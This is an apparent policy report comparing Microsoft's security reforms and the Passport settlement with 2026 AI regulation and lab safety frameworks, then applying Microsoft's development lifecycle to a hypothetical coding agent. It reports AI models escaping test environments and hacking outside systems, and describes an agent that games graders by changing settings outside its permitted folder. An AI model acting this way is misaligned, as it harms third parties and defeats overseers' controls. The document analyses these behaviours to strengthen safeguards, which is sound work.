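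The case depended on what Microsoft had promised. The company had told users that Passport was "protected by powerful online security", and the FTC alleged that it had not taken reasonable steps to make this true. The agency also alleged that most people who paid through Passport Wallet got the same security they would have had buying from the same sites without it. The FTC did not have to find a break-in before bringing the case. Microsoft settled without admitting that it had broken the law.

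The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2002) required Microsoft to keep a written security programme for Passport for 20 years and name the employees accountable for it. Microsoft had to look for risks in staff training, software design and its response to attacks, then build safeguards and test them. An independent professional had to certify within a year, and every two years after that, that the programme was working. InternetNews' *Microsoft Cuts Passport Deal With FTC* reports that there was no fine, but that later violations could cost $11,000 each per day, about what Microsoft made in operating income every 30 seconds that year.

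The order broadly resembles the SDL. But it covered only Passport and similar services, so Microsoft could have obeyed it without changing Windows, and it came four months after the Windows halt had ended. In an interview Microsoft published about the settlement, one of its executives conceded that some past statements could have been "less enthusiastic" and said the company had already changed them. A company can comply with a law against false promises by improving its product or by promising less, and Microsoft seems to have done some of each.

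The FTC's chairman suggested that rival services read the order carefully, according to a newspaper report that Catavault quoted in its comment on the settlement. His suggestion warned other companies, though mainly those that boasted about their security.

Lawmakers could have gone further and made software companies pay for the damage their flaws caused. In January 2002, the month of Gates's memo, a panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and technology, suggested that policymakers consider this. Software licences usually left customers to bear such losses. The argument for liability is Anderson's point about cash machines, that whoever pays for a failure tries harder to prevent it.

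The main difficulty is deciding who caused the failure. In the case of Code Red, a court would have had to divide the blame among whoever wrote the worm, the many victims who had not installed Microsoft's fix, and Microsoft itself, which wrote the flaw the worm exploited. Congress never passed a general liability law for software.

Meanwhile, the White House was drafting a national cybersecurity strategy under Richard Clarke, the president's adviser on the subject. It published a draft in September 2002 and the final version in February 2003. The final version relied on voluntary cooperation and rejected regulation as the main way to secure computer networks.

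Lawmakers took much longer to require something like the SDL. The EU's 2024 Cyber Resilience Act requires companies that sell software and connected devices in the EU to build security into product development. Its main requirements take effect in December 2027, almost 26 years after the memo.

### The White House accord

AI companies got the White House's attention much faster. On 29 September 2026, eleven weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Microsoft, which also trains models of its own, is not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

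- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, in training and in use, including whether it hacks systems it was not meant to touch;
- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

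Large public companies check their accounts in much the same way. The similarity may reflect the background of Jay Clayton, who chairs the administration's AI task force and used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission. But an accountant can check a company's books against detailed public rules, and there are no comparable rules for a model's behaviour.

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. The companies will therefore write the standards themselves, and may hire their auditors before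 the standards are finished. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for completing their work.

According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That fairly describes what went wrong in July, but an auditor also needs to know how often a model can do this and still pass. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, and these commitments do not specify whether models with that record should pass.

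A company that misses a date or fails its audit faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Amodei said it was only "a start". Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, writes that the companies already had several of the practices in place and that these do not always work.

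The FTC could perhaps supply the penalty that the accord lacks. If a lab told customers it followed the accord when it did not, it would be making the kind of false promise that got Microsoft into trouble over Passport. But the agency would have to show that the lab had misled people, and Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules, so the labs probably have little to fear from the FTC for now.

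In June Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to work with developers before they release frontier models. FGS Global (2026) describes this as a compromise with national security hawks who wanted mandatory reviews. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that the White House announced the system in August but kept the process classified.

### Binding rules in Europe and two American states

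The EU's AI Act has much heavier penalties. It requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, examine models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales. For OpenAI, which expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026, the maximum fine would be about $1.05 billion. That is ten times what Gates said Microsoft's halt had cost, but OpenAI burns that much cash in eight and a half days.

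OpenAI and Anthropic are the first big test of these powers. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office after the summer's break-ins, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests to leading developers cover security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape, as well as outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission is officially still assessing the replies, but it could open formal investigations in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

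The companies have a serious defence, because the Act exempts research and both sets of break-ins happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers a model that escapes from a test. People familiar with the inquiry think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

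The exemption seems less likely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, than OpenAI's unreleased research model. If lawyers for the labs are right about the exemption, the Commission's strongest powers would not apply at the stage when most of the known incidents occurred.

California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a frontier safety framework, a policy that specifies which safeguards each dangerous capability requires before a model is used or released. They must also publish a safety report with each new frontier model, protect employees who raise concerns, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals about 12 minutes of OpenAI's cash burn.

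New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. Its maximum fines are a tenth of those in the version legislators first passed.

| | Main duties | Time to report a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Controls, internal checks, outside auditor, board committee | None set | None |
| EU AI Act | Test models, assess and reduce risks, report incidents | Without undue delay | 3% of annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
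| California | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Similar to California's | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The state laws might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in either. California's law, as the legislature passed it, treats an incident as critical if someone dies or is hurt, if the harm amounts to a catastrophe, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and OpenAI could dispute whether the deception criterion was met.

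The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers an incident. A 72-hour limit would not have helped Anthropic notice January's break-in any sooner, and it may even give a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against searching old logs.

### Bills in Congress

On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have made safety reviews mandatory. He sought unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). The defeat is therefore little indication of how many senators would support the bill. Two weeks earlier, John Kennedy, a Republican, had failed to advance a bill on emergency shutdowns by the same procedure, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI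 ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

A group of senators had been negotiating a stronger bill. Their draft would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. No other American proposal that got this far would have come as close to giving the government a veto over releases. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September. The Speaker of the House offered "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

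A federal law could also leave the labs with fewer duties than they have now. The Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would have done so for three years. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that would instead write recent and pending state laws into national law, according to Khan (2026). That would give the company one set of rules and keep most of its existing duties.

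### How the two periods compare

The Passport order had more legal force than the accord, even though it covered a minor product and the accord covers the labs' most important ones. Microsoft had to satisfy an outside assessor for 20 years or risk penalties, whereas the labs have so far agreed only to hire one. In Europe, however, the labs face fines and sales restrictions, which no regulator was threatening to impose on Microsoft over the security of Windows.

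The old and new rules contain little technical detail. The FTC told Microsoft to find its risks and control them, and the EU and California ask roughly the same of AI developers. Microsoft's assessors could rely on procedures and standards "generally accepted in the profession", in the order's words. Model evaluation is a much younger field, and its methods change with each generation of models.

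The FTC took 13 months to go from a complaint to a settlement. About five months after the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission had reached the point of possibly opening an investigation. Labs replace their models every few months, so a case about one model could easily end after its developer has stopped selling it. An order about how a company works, like the Passport order, would stay relevant longer than an order to repair a particular model.

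### Whether the threat of law moved Microsoft

The law itself did so little that Microsoft may have reformed to head off harsher government action. The timing gives this some support. The FTC's investigation followed a complaint made six months before the memo, Clarke's team was working on its strategy, and Microsoft had just been through the monopoly case.

But Lipner's group planned the Windows halt in December 2001, before the National Academies made their suggestion about liability. The threat of regulation receded in February 2003, when the final strategy favoured voluntary action. If that threat had been Microsoft's main reason for working on security, the work should have slowed afterwards, but the company made the SDL mandatory in 2004. The Blaster worm and the Air Force's complaints explain that decision better than the prospect of action by Congress. The threat of law probably affected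 Microsoft more than actual law did, but both had much less effect than worms and customers.

The case that such a threat helped produce the accord is slightly stronger. The companies signed it five weeks before the midterm elections, when their leaders were "bracing for a Democrat-controlled Congress", according to Gold's *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (2026). Democrats then won the elections. Against this explanation, several of the same executives had been publicly asking for regulation, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump and Congress were in no hurry to provide it.

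### What earlier accords produced

The labs had made voluntary promises before the accord. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, told the White House that they would have their models tested before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, and most of the leading labs now have one. California then made publishing a framework a legal duty. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* likewise treats the White House commitments as a possible basis for a national law.

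These promises have outlasted President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policy, now lists it as defunct under the title *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

Voluntary accords can lead to lasting procedures, at least over three years. It is less clear whether accords keep companies following those procedures when compliance is expensive. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its safety report weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI itself decides when its policy requires it to stop. Microsoft's SDL lasted without an accord because managers required product teams to follow it.

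### Self-regulation or law

The best argument for self-regulation is that nobody yet knows what a good rule would be. A law passed in 2002 might have required the government evaluation that Windows 2000 passed before Blaster infected it. That would have given Microsoft's engineers a lot of paperwork and might have delayed the SDL, which they developed by trial and error. AI labs could similarly train their models to pass whatever test the law named. Governments can also misuse their power over the labs, as Anthropic would say the Pentagon did.

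The labs' own record is an argument for the other side. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Hugging Face, as a bystander, could not have negotiated better safeguards in advance.

Competition further strengthens the case for law, because a legal duty imposes similar costs on every lab. Law also avoids the antitrust problem, since companies that obey the same statute have not made an agreement with each other.

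California's approach is a reasonable compromise for now. Each lab writes its own safety framework, so the state does not have to guess which tests will make sense next year, and the state can penalise a lab that does not follow its framework. The drawback, which the Passport case exposed, is that a lab that fears the penalty can promise less in its framework without breaking any rule, unless the law also sets a minimum.

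## The secure development lifecycle applied to an AI model, stage by stage

A legal minimum for AI labs would have to specify what a lab does while it is building a model, and Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) is the obvious starting point. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) says that the halts of 2002 compressed work that belonged in several stages of development into a short period. The SDL spread that work back across those stages.

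Lipner and Howard's most striking result was for the web server that Code Red and Nimda had attacked. Gartner had complained that fixes for the old version arrived almost weekly. Microsoft released a new version with Windows Server 2003 and issued one security bulletin for it in the next two years, about a component that the standard installation left out. Lipner and Howard admitted that their samples were small, and they were judging their own work, but a change that large is hard to explain without a real improvement in security.

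A lab could copy much of the SDL fairly easily because it also writes a lot of ordinary software. The parts that depend on people reading code are harder to replace.

### The seven stages

The SDL has five core phases, with staff training before them and security response after them. Microsoft's guide for other companies (2010) listed 16 mandatory practices, one for training and three for each core phase. By 2005 Microsoft required the SDL for any software that would handle personal information, run inside an organisation or connect to a network. Lipner and Howard gave a series of games for very young children as an example of an exempt product.

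The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, proposed a lifecycle for frontier AI in 2023. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* divides the work into six phases, drawing on earlier descriptions by the OECD and OpenAI. They match the SDL's stages only roughly:

| SDL stage | What goes in | What comes out | Matching phase for an AI model | How well it carries over |
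|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Staff who know little about security | Staff who take a class every year | None | Well |
| Requirements | Plans for the product | A security adviser, goals, limits on flaws at release | Plan | Well for software, poorly for behaviour |
| Design | Requirements | Threat models, a list of exposed features | Plan | Well |
| Implementation | Design and threat models | Code that tools and people have checked | Collect data; train and align | Changes meaning; static analysis has no counterpart |
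| Verification | Finished code | Test results, updated threat models | Evaluate and mitigate | Changes meaning |
| Release | Tested product | An approved and archived version, a response plan | Staged deployment | Well |
| Response | Reports of flaws | Fixes, changes to the process | Monitor | Well, except for the repair |

The table makes both processes look more sequential than they are. The institute considers the 2010 version of the SDL dated because it assumes that a team finishes each phase before starting the next, while programmers now tend to release software in short cycles. Lipner and Howard had already described Microsoft's actual process as a spiral, with teams revisiting the requirements and design while coding. Microsoft (2024) has since moved to what it calls a "continuous SDL". A lab would probably repeat the cycle even more often, since it can test a partly trained model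 and then change the data.

### What the published adaptations cover

Government agencies and Microsoft itself have adapted secure development to AI. The most detailed version comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it as SP 800-218A. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, list 48 tasks. Of these, 42 come from NIST's general guide to secure software, a few of them reworded. The six new tasks are to:

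- monitor how software behaves in the environments where staff develop it;
- protect training and testing data from tampering;
- protect the model's weights;
- check data for signs of tampering and bias before using it;
- record where the data came from, if anyone knows;
- include examples of attacks in the training and testing data.

Booth and colleagues had nothing specific to AI to add for ten of the 48 tasks, which is fairly good evidence that ordinary software security carries over to AI. But their NIST document covers only cybersecurity and leaves out what happens once a model is in use.

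The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led work on a broader set of guidelines, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which came out in November 2023. Agencies from 16 other countries joined them, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and operation. The last two parts include incident management and monitoring of a system's behaviour and inputs, according to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. CISA (2023) stressed that the guidelines apply to every kind of AI system, but they are written mainly for companies that build products on somebody else's model, so they are less specific about the problems of training a frontier model.

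Microsoft announced its own extension, SDL for AI, in February 2026. It argues that training data and weights need as much protection as source code, and that models and agents now change too fast for traditional reviews. The extension adds six areas: threat modelling for AI, monitoring, protection of an AI system's memory, agent identity and permissions, model publishing, and ways to shut a system down. Microsoft promised practical guidance on each area in the following months, so the extension was then closer to a plan than to a process another company could follow.

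These documents mostly cover protecting an AI system from attackers. A lab also has to govern how its model behaves when nobody is attacking it, which is a separate job. A lab could guard its weights perfectly and still train a model that breaks into other companies, or it could train a well-behaved model and lose the weights to thieves, who could then retrain it for any purpose. The Hugging Face break-in involved failures of both kinds, because OpenAI's test environment had security holes and its agents exploited them.

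The institute's lifecycle covers behaviour more directly. It includes a phase for aligning the model, and the lab is meant to set requirements for behaviour before training starts. It is much less detailed than NIST's list, and the institute acknowledges that there is no agreement on which activities belong in each phase.

### Training and requirements

Suppose a lab applies these stages to a coding agent it is building, which must not alter files outside the customer's project. The customer gives the agent a folder, and the agent can edit files, install software packages and run commands.

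Microsoft trained its own staff in security because universities had not. Lipner and Howard found that even graduates who had studied security knew more about cryptography than about the programming errors behind most attacks. Everyone who worked on software took a refresher course each year, and teams about to begin a review usually had half a day of live training. A lab could easily copy this. Booth and colleagues recommend that the training cover attacks on AI models, and NCSC and CISA want data scientists and senior leaders to understand the threats too.

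The lab's programmers would learn, for instance, that a file inside a project can be a link to a file somewhere else. The people who write training tasks need to learn that if a grader checks only that the finished program works, it will give full marks to a model that changed many of the computer's settings to make it work. NIST's advice on staff training is about cybersecurity, so the lab would have to add the second lesson itself.

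At the requirements stage, a Microsoft product team asked the central security team for an adviser, who stayed with the project until release. The product team and the adviser then agreed on a "bug bar", a limit on the severity of known flaws in the finished product. A typical bar allowed no known vulnerabilities that Microsoft would rate critical or important. Microsoft's guide warns teams never to relax the bar once set, presumably because the temptation grows as the release date approaches.

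The institute asks for something similar in its planning phase. A lab would write down what it expects the model to be able to do, set the requirements it must later meet to go ahead, and have outside experts review its safety plans. The institute also suggests borrowing from aviation, where engineers must trace every safety requirement to the code that meets it. They must also show that all the code serves a requirement, since unwanted functions can cause accidents.

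Developers seem unable to meet the second half of that rule for an AI model. A lab can test whether a model meets its requirements, but it can't list everything else the model has learned. The institute concedes that adapting the method would take substantial innovation, because the method depends on people being able to understand the code.

For the coding agent, even a simple rule needs some work. Programs routinely write temporary files outside the project, and package installers keep copies of what they download. The lab might settle on two requirements:

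- No program that the agent starts can write anywhere except the project folder and a temporary folder.
- The model tries to write elsewhere in fewer than one task in 10,000, and if something blocks it, it stops and asks the customer.

The first requirement applies to software and can be absolute, but the second applies to behaviour and probably has to be a rate, because a model can respond differently each time it attempts the same task. A lab could meet a bar of "no known cases" by testing less thoroughly, even though that bar sounds stricter than a rate.

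### Design

The main task in the design phase is threat modelling. For each component, Microsoft's developers listed what they needed to protect and every way someone could reach it. They estimated how likely each threat was and chose a defence. Microsoft's central security team considered threat modelling the most important part of the SDL because it showed developers and testers where to concentrate. Counts of flaws understated its value, since much of its benefit came from preventing them.

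Threat modelling carries over well to AI, though there is more to protect. Microsoft's list of what to protect now includes users' safety, their trust in a system's output, and the integrity of an agent's actions. Booth and colleagues add threats such as poisoned training data and stolen weights. NCSC and CISA also ask what would happen to users and wider society if an AI component "behaves unexpectedly", even without an attacker.

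That last question changes the exercise because the model is now both something to protect and a possible source of harm. An attacker might hide an instruction in the documentation of a package that the coding agent downloads. The agent could also do damage without an attacker. Suppose a project's tests fail because of a setting in the customer's home folder. A model trained to get tests to pass may well change that setting.

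The SDL aimed to reduce the number of flaws and make the remaining ones less severe, according to Howard's *How Do They Do It?*. The lab can do the same with its two requirements: training should make attempts rarer, and restrictions on the software should make the remaining attempts harmless. Microsoft recommends giving an agent only the access it needs and asking for confirmation before it does anything risky. NCSC and CISA also call for restrictions on the actions an AI component can take, such as changing files.

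The operating system has to enforce the rule by making everything outside the two permitted folders read-only for any program the model starts. A check in the model's file-editing tool would not be enough, because the model can also write and run a short program that changes files without using that tool.

Supply-chain checks also belong at this stage and need little adaptation. Microsoft's teams had to plan for the security of any outside code they used. NCSC and CISA want companies to treat outside models as untrusted code, scanning them and running them in isolation, because opening a model file can run hidden commands.

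### Implementation

In the implementation phase, Microsoft's programmers wrote the product using approved tools. They could not use functions with a history of causing flaws, such as those that copy text without checking that it fits in the available space. They then ran static analysis, in which a program reads source code without running it and flags patterns that are often mistakes. The tools missed some errors, so experienced developers also read the most important code.

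A lab can do all of this for the software around its model. In the example, static analysis might catch a programmer who forgot to check where a link leads. But the institute notes that static analysis would find errors only in the training algorithms, not in the model itself. None of the model's weights corresponds to a rule about where to save files. Booth and colleagues recommend scanning models for malware and backdoors. Researchers can also find signs of some behaviours in a model's weights, but they have no scanner that lists a model's faults the way a code scanner lists suspicious lines.

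The nearest thing to a coding rule for a model is a decision about what data to train it on. Microsoft banned unsafe functions so that programmers could not misuse them, and a lab can similarly exclude material it doesn't want a model to learn. The institute says OpenAI used automated classifiers and a word list to filter erotic text out of GPT-4's training data. It suggests that labs might also remove research on making pathogens more dangerous, because it is hard to reliably stop a model from using what it has already learned.

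Leaving data out of training is a weaker safeguard than banning a function. Code that never calls an unsafe function can't contain that mistake, but a model may infer what was in the missing documents from the ones that remain. Filtering would not help much with the coding agent either, because it needs the same command to save files inside the project that it wrongly uses to change files outside it. A model trained without that command would be useless.

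A lab also has to check that nobody has tampered with the data it keeps. Microsoft gives the example of a system that recognises users from images. If an attacker slips the right examples into its training data, the system might let in anyone who shows it a picture of a raccoon with a monocle. Booth and colleagues recommend checking where data came from, but admit this is not always possible because some datasets have no known origin.

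The coding agent will learn how to treat files mostly from its training tasks and from how the lab scores them. After each task, the grader should inspect the whole computer and give no credit if anything outside the permitted folders has changed. In some tasks, the quickest solution should involve changing something outside those folders. Others should be impossible without doing so, so that the right response is to stop and ask.

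A badly designed training task can therefore do the same kind of damage as a coding error. Anthropic seems to have treated its tasks like code in the spring, when it froze changes to them so that staff could check them. That may be the closest any lab has come to Microsoft's code reviews. It gives less assurance, though, because reviewers can read what code will do but have to guess what a model will learn from a task.

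### Verification

When the code was complete, Microsoft's testers ran the product and watched for problems such as corrupted memory. They also used fuzz testing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed data to see whether it fails. Because finished products often differ from their original designs, the team also rechecked its threat models.

This phase turned the Windows halt of 2002 into a regular practice. The original halt came late in development only because Windows Server was nearly finished when Microsoft decided to stop. Lipner and Howard concluded that the timing was good anyway, since reviewers could examine the finished product along with old code that nobody had touched for years. Each product team then held its own "security push" while customers were testing the beta version. A lab could do the same by scheduling a short halt for each major model, which would be easier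 to plan for than a halt after a crisis.

In the institute's corresponding phase, staff and outsiders test the model and try to provoke harmful behaviour. The lab then retrains the model or adds safeguards, and delays the model if neither is enough. Booth and colleagues recommend testing a model again whenever a lab retrains it or adds a data source.

Like fuzz testing, these evaluations cannot guarantee to find every fault. When malformed data crashes a program, though, a programmer can usually trace the crash to a particular piece of code. If a model changes the wrong file, the lab has a record of what the model did, and perhaps of its written reasoning, but no faulty line of code to correct.

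Microsoft also learned not to rely heavily on late tests. Lipner and Howard wrote of tests in which experts act as attackers that "penetration testing is not the way to achieve security". If such a test found many flaws near the end, the team was supposed to find out why the earlier stages had missed them. In 2023 the institute found that most proposals for AI safety concentrated on testing a finished model and fixing the problems found, and it called for more work at the earlier stages. Labs thus depend most on late testing, the kind of check Microsoft trusted least. They have a reasonable excuse, because they can't read a model the way Microsoft could read its code.

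The lab might test the coding agent on 30,000 tasks, using computers that it wipes afterwards. A model that broke the rule once in 10,000 tasks would have only about a 5% chance of completing them all without a violation. Suppose the model tries to write outside the permitted folders 12 times and the operating system blocks every attempt. The software has met its requirement, but the model has made one attempt per 2,500 tasks, four times the rate its own requirement allows. The lab would miss this failure if it counted only altered files.

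If the lab followed Microsoft's approach, it would look for the training tasks that rewarded this behaviour. Training the model on those 12 cases alone would be quicker, but it would be like fixing only the flaws that a penetration test happened to find.

Testing an agent also carries a risk that the original SDL had little reason to consider. Unlike an unfinished copy of Windows, an agent may try to leave the computer it is being tested on, and it can do real harm during training and testing, before any of the checks at release. NIST's new task of monitoring development environments addresses this risk, and Booth and colleagues gave it high priority in July 2024. Two years later, OpenAI had this kind of monitoring but was not applying it to the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

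### Release

Before release, a security team that had not built the product reviewed it, and the adviser had to certify that it met the requirements. The product team also wrote an emergency plan naming people who could make decisions at any hour. It archived everything it might need for later repairs, including source code and threat models.

Labs can archive models too, though less completely. Booth and colleagues want labs to record the whole training process and digitally sign models so that customers can confirm they are genuine. They warn that labs have trouble tracking everything that went into the final weights, and advise documenting whatever the secure process does not cover.

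Microsoft says it now releases each new version of its software first to the team that made it, then to all employees, then to customers who have volunteered for early versions, and finally to everyone else. The institute proposes much the same for AI, starting with trusted partners. But a lab should be more careful than Microsoft about the first group, because the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that were still inside the companies or with their testers.

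The institute also treats publishing a model's weights as a separate decision. A lab can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that other people have downloaded.

The lab with the coding agent would archive the model, its instructions and the restrictions on its software together with the test results, because it tested them as a set. OpenAI found after the Hugging Face break-in that the instructions and software around a model can greatly change how it behaves. If the lab also sells access to the model alone, customers will connect it to their own tools, perhaps without restricting its access to files. Booth and colleagues suggest that contracts specify which company is responsible for each security task. The lab could use such a contract to require customers to add their own restrictions, but it would struggle to check that they had.

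### Response

Microsoft assumed that some flaws would survive its work before release. When someone reported one, the company investigated, warned its customers and issued a fix, then tried to find out which part of the process had failed. A single mistake might need only a fix, while a more general problem could lead to better scanning tools or a review of a whole part of the product. Microsoft's guide recommends updating the process once a year, or immediately if a new type of vulnerability appears.

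A lab can adopt most of this unchanged, including the emergency contacts and the investigation afterwards. The institute also suggests ways to limit harm while the lab works on a repair, including blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use the model, turning off particular features and shutting the model down. Booth and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance when they would stop using a model or return to an earlier version, and to make sure they can carry on without it.

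The repair is less straightforward, because the effects of retraining on a model's behaviour are harder to predict than those of a software patch. Suppose a customer reports that the coding agent changed a settings file in her home folder. The lab's engineers discover that someone had exempted the package installer from the restrictions on writing files. They patch the software the same day by removing the exemption, and the agent can no longer reach the file by that route on any customer's computer.

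The model will still try to change such files, however. The lab can turn off package installation for a while or go back to the previous model. It can then correct its training tasks, retrain the model, rerun all 30,000 tests and test whatever else the retraining might have affected.

Finding the root cause may take longer than any of this. Microsoft's engineers could search their code for other examples of the same mistake and remove them together. NIST's list includes that task, but Booth and colleagues added nothing about AI to it or to nine others. They note that keeping the training data can help a lab find some root causes. In this case the lab could look up every training task that involved installing a package and check whether the grader detected changes outside the project. If the grader detected them all, the lab would still not know why the model keeps looking for holes in its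 software, even after fixing this one.

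## Who has the power to stop a release

Suppose the coding agent's launch date arrives and the model still tries to write outside its permitted folders four times as often as the lab's requirement allows. The product team wants to ship anyway, because the operating system blocks the attempts and customers are waiting. The requirement matters only if someone can stop the launch and the people who want to ship can't easily overrule them. A release gate is a review, run by people with that power, that a product must pass before it ships.

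### Microsoft's final review

Microsoft introduced its release gate, the Final Security Review, shortly before Windows Server 2003 came out. According to Lipner and Howard, the central security team ran the review two to six months before a product's completion, when the code had mostly stopped changing but there was still time to fix problems. The product team completed a questionnaire and an interview. Reviewers checked how the product would cope with newly discovered flaws in similar software, and for a major release they also tried to break into it.

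They also rechecked bugs that the product team had first called security flaws and later decided were harmless. This was a sensible precaution, because relabeling a flaw was the easiest way to meet the bug bar.

The reviewers belonged to the Secure Windows Initiative, which had given product teams optional advice since before the memo and could now withhold approval. Under Microsoft's 2010 guide for other companies, a product team that can't agree with its security adviser must either fix the problems or take the dispute to senior executives, who can let the product ship. The adviser's refusal therefore holds only while executives support it. Lipner and Howard similarly say that the 2002 halts would have been much harder without active support from top management.

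The first review significantly changed the default settings of Windows Server 2003. Lipner and Howard do not name a product that failed a review. This is not strong evidence that the reviews were lax, since a team that expects a strict review will usually fix its worst problems beforehand, but it makes it hard to know how often the reviewers refused approval.

Two decades later, outsiders prompted the clearest public case of Microsoft holding back a product for security. In May 2024 the company announced Recall, a Windows feature that regularly takes screenshots so that users can search them later. Security researchers showed that malicious software on the same computer could read what Recall had stored. Microsoft postponed the feature five days before its planned launch in June, redesigned it, and released it generally in April 2025. Microsoft requires all its development teams to follow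 the SDL, which has mandatory approvals in each phase, so Recall had presumably received some of those approvals before the researchers found the problem.

### How a lab's framework works

A frontier safety framework is a lab's closest equivalent to the bug bar and the final review, but it starts from what a model can do rather than from flaws that testers have found, as the bug bar does.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a model's ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, to hack, and to speed up AI research. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in hacking if, for example, it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model.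 A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI is supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient.

OpenAI staff test the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders that judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a second report on the safeguards and the remaining risk. The committee can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose different conditions. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

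OpenAI's committee is weaker than Microsoft's security advisers were. The company's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and can decide without them, and under its framework the committee cannot "filibuster". A Microsoft product team that wanted to ship over its adviser's objection had to take the case to executives, whereas at OpenAI the decision already belongs to the chief executive, and anyone who objects has to persuade the board to intervene.

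The framework also covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Hugging Face break-in fell far below that threshold. OpenAI has other rules for lesser harms, but a model could occasionally break into a company without posing the kind of risk that would hold back its release under this framework.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on a report every three to six months that covers all the company's public models and its riskiest internal ones. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about any model. The officer's duties include approving relevant decisions to develop or release models, but the policy includes no rule for disagreements between the two.

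They normally decide first and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose Anthropic's directors. But both bodies must approve in advance if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. This is a good rule, because a lab could use that argument every time. However, Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he describes as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

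The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Company councils must accept the case before a public release.

| | Who decides | What should cause a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's SDL | The security adviser, or executives if the product team appeals | Known flaws above the agreed limit |
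| OpenAI, April 2025 | The chief executive or a delegate, though the board can reverse the decision | A High or Critical model without sufficient safeguards |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and trust in some cases | A highly capable model without a strong safety argument, but only in certain competitive conditions |
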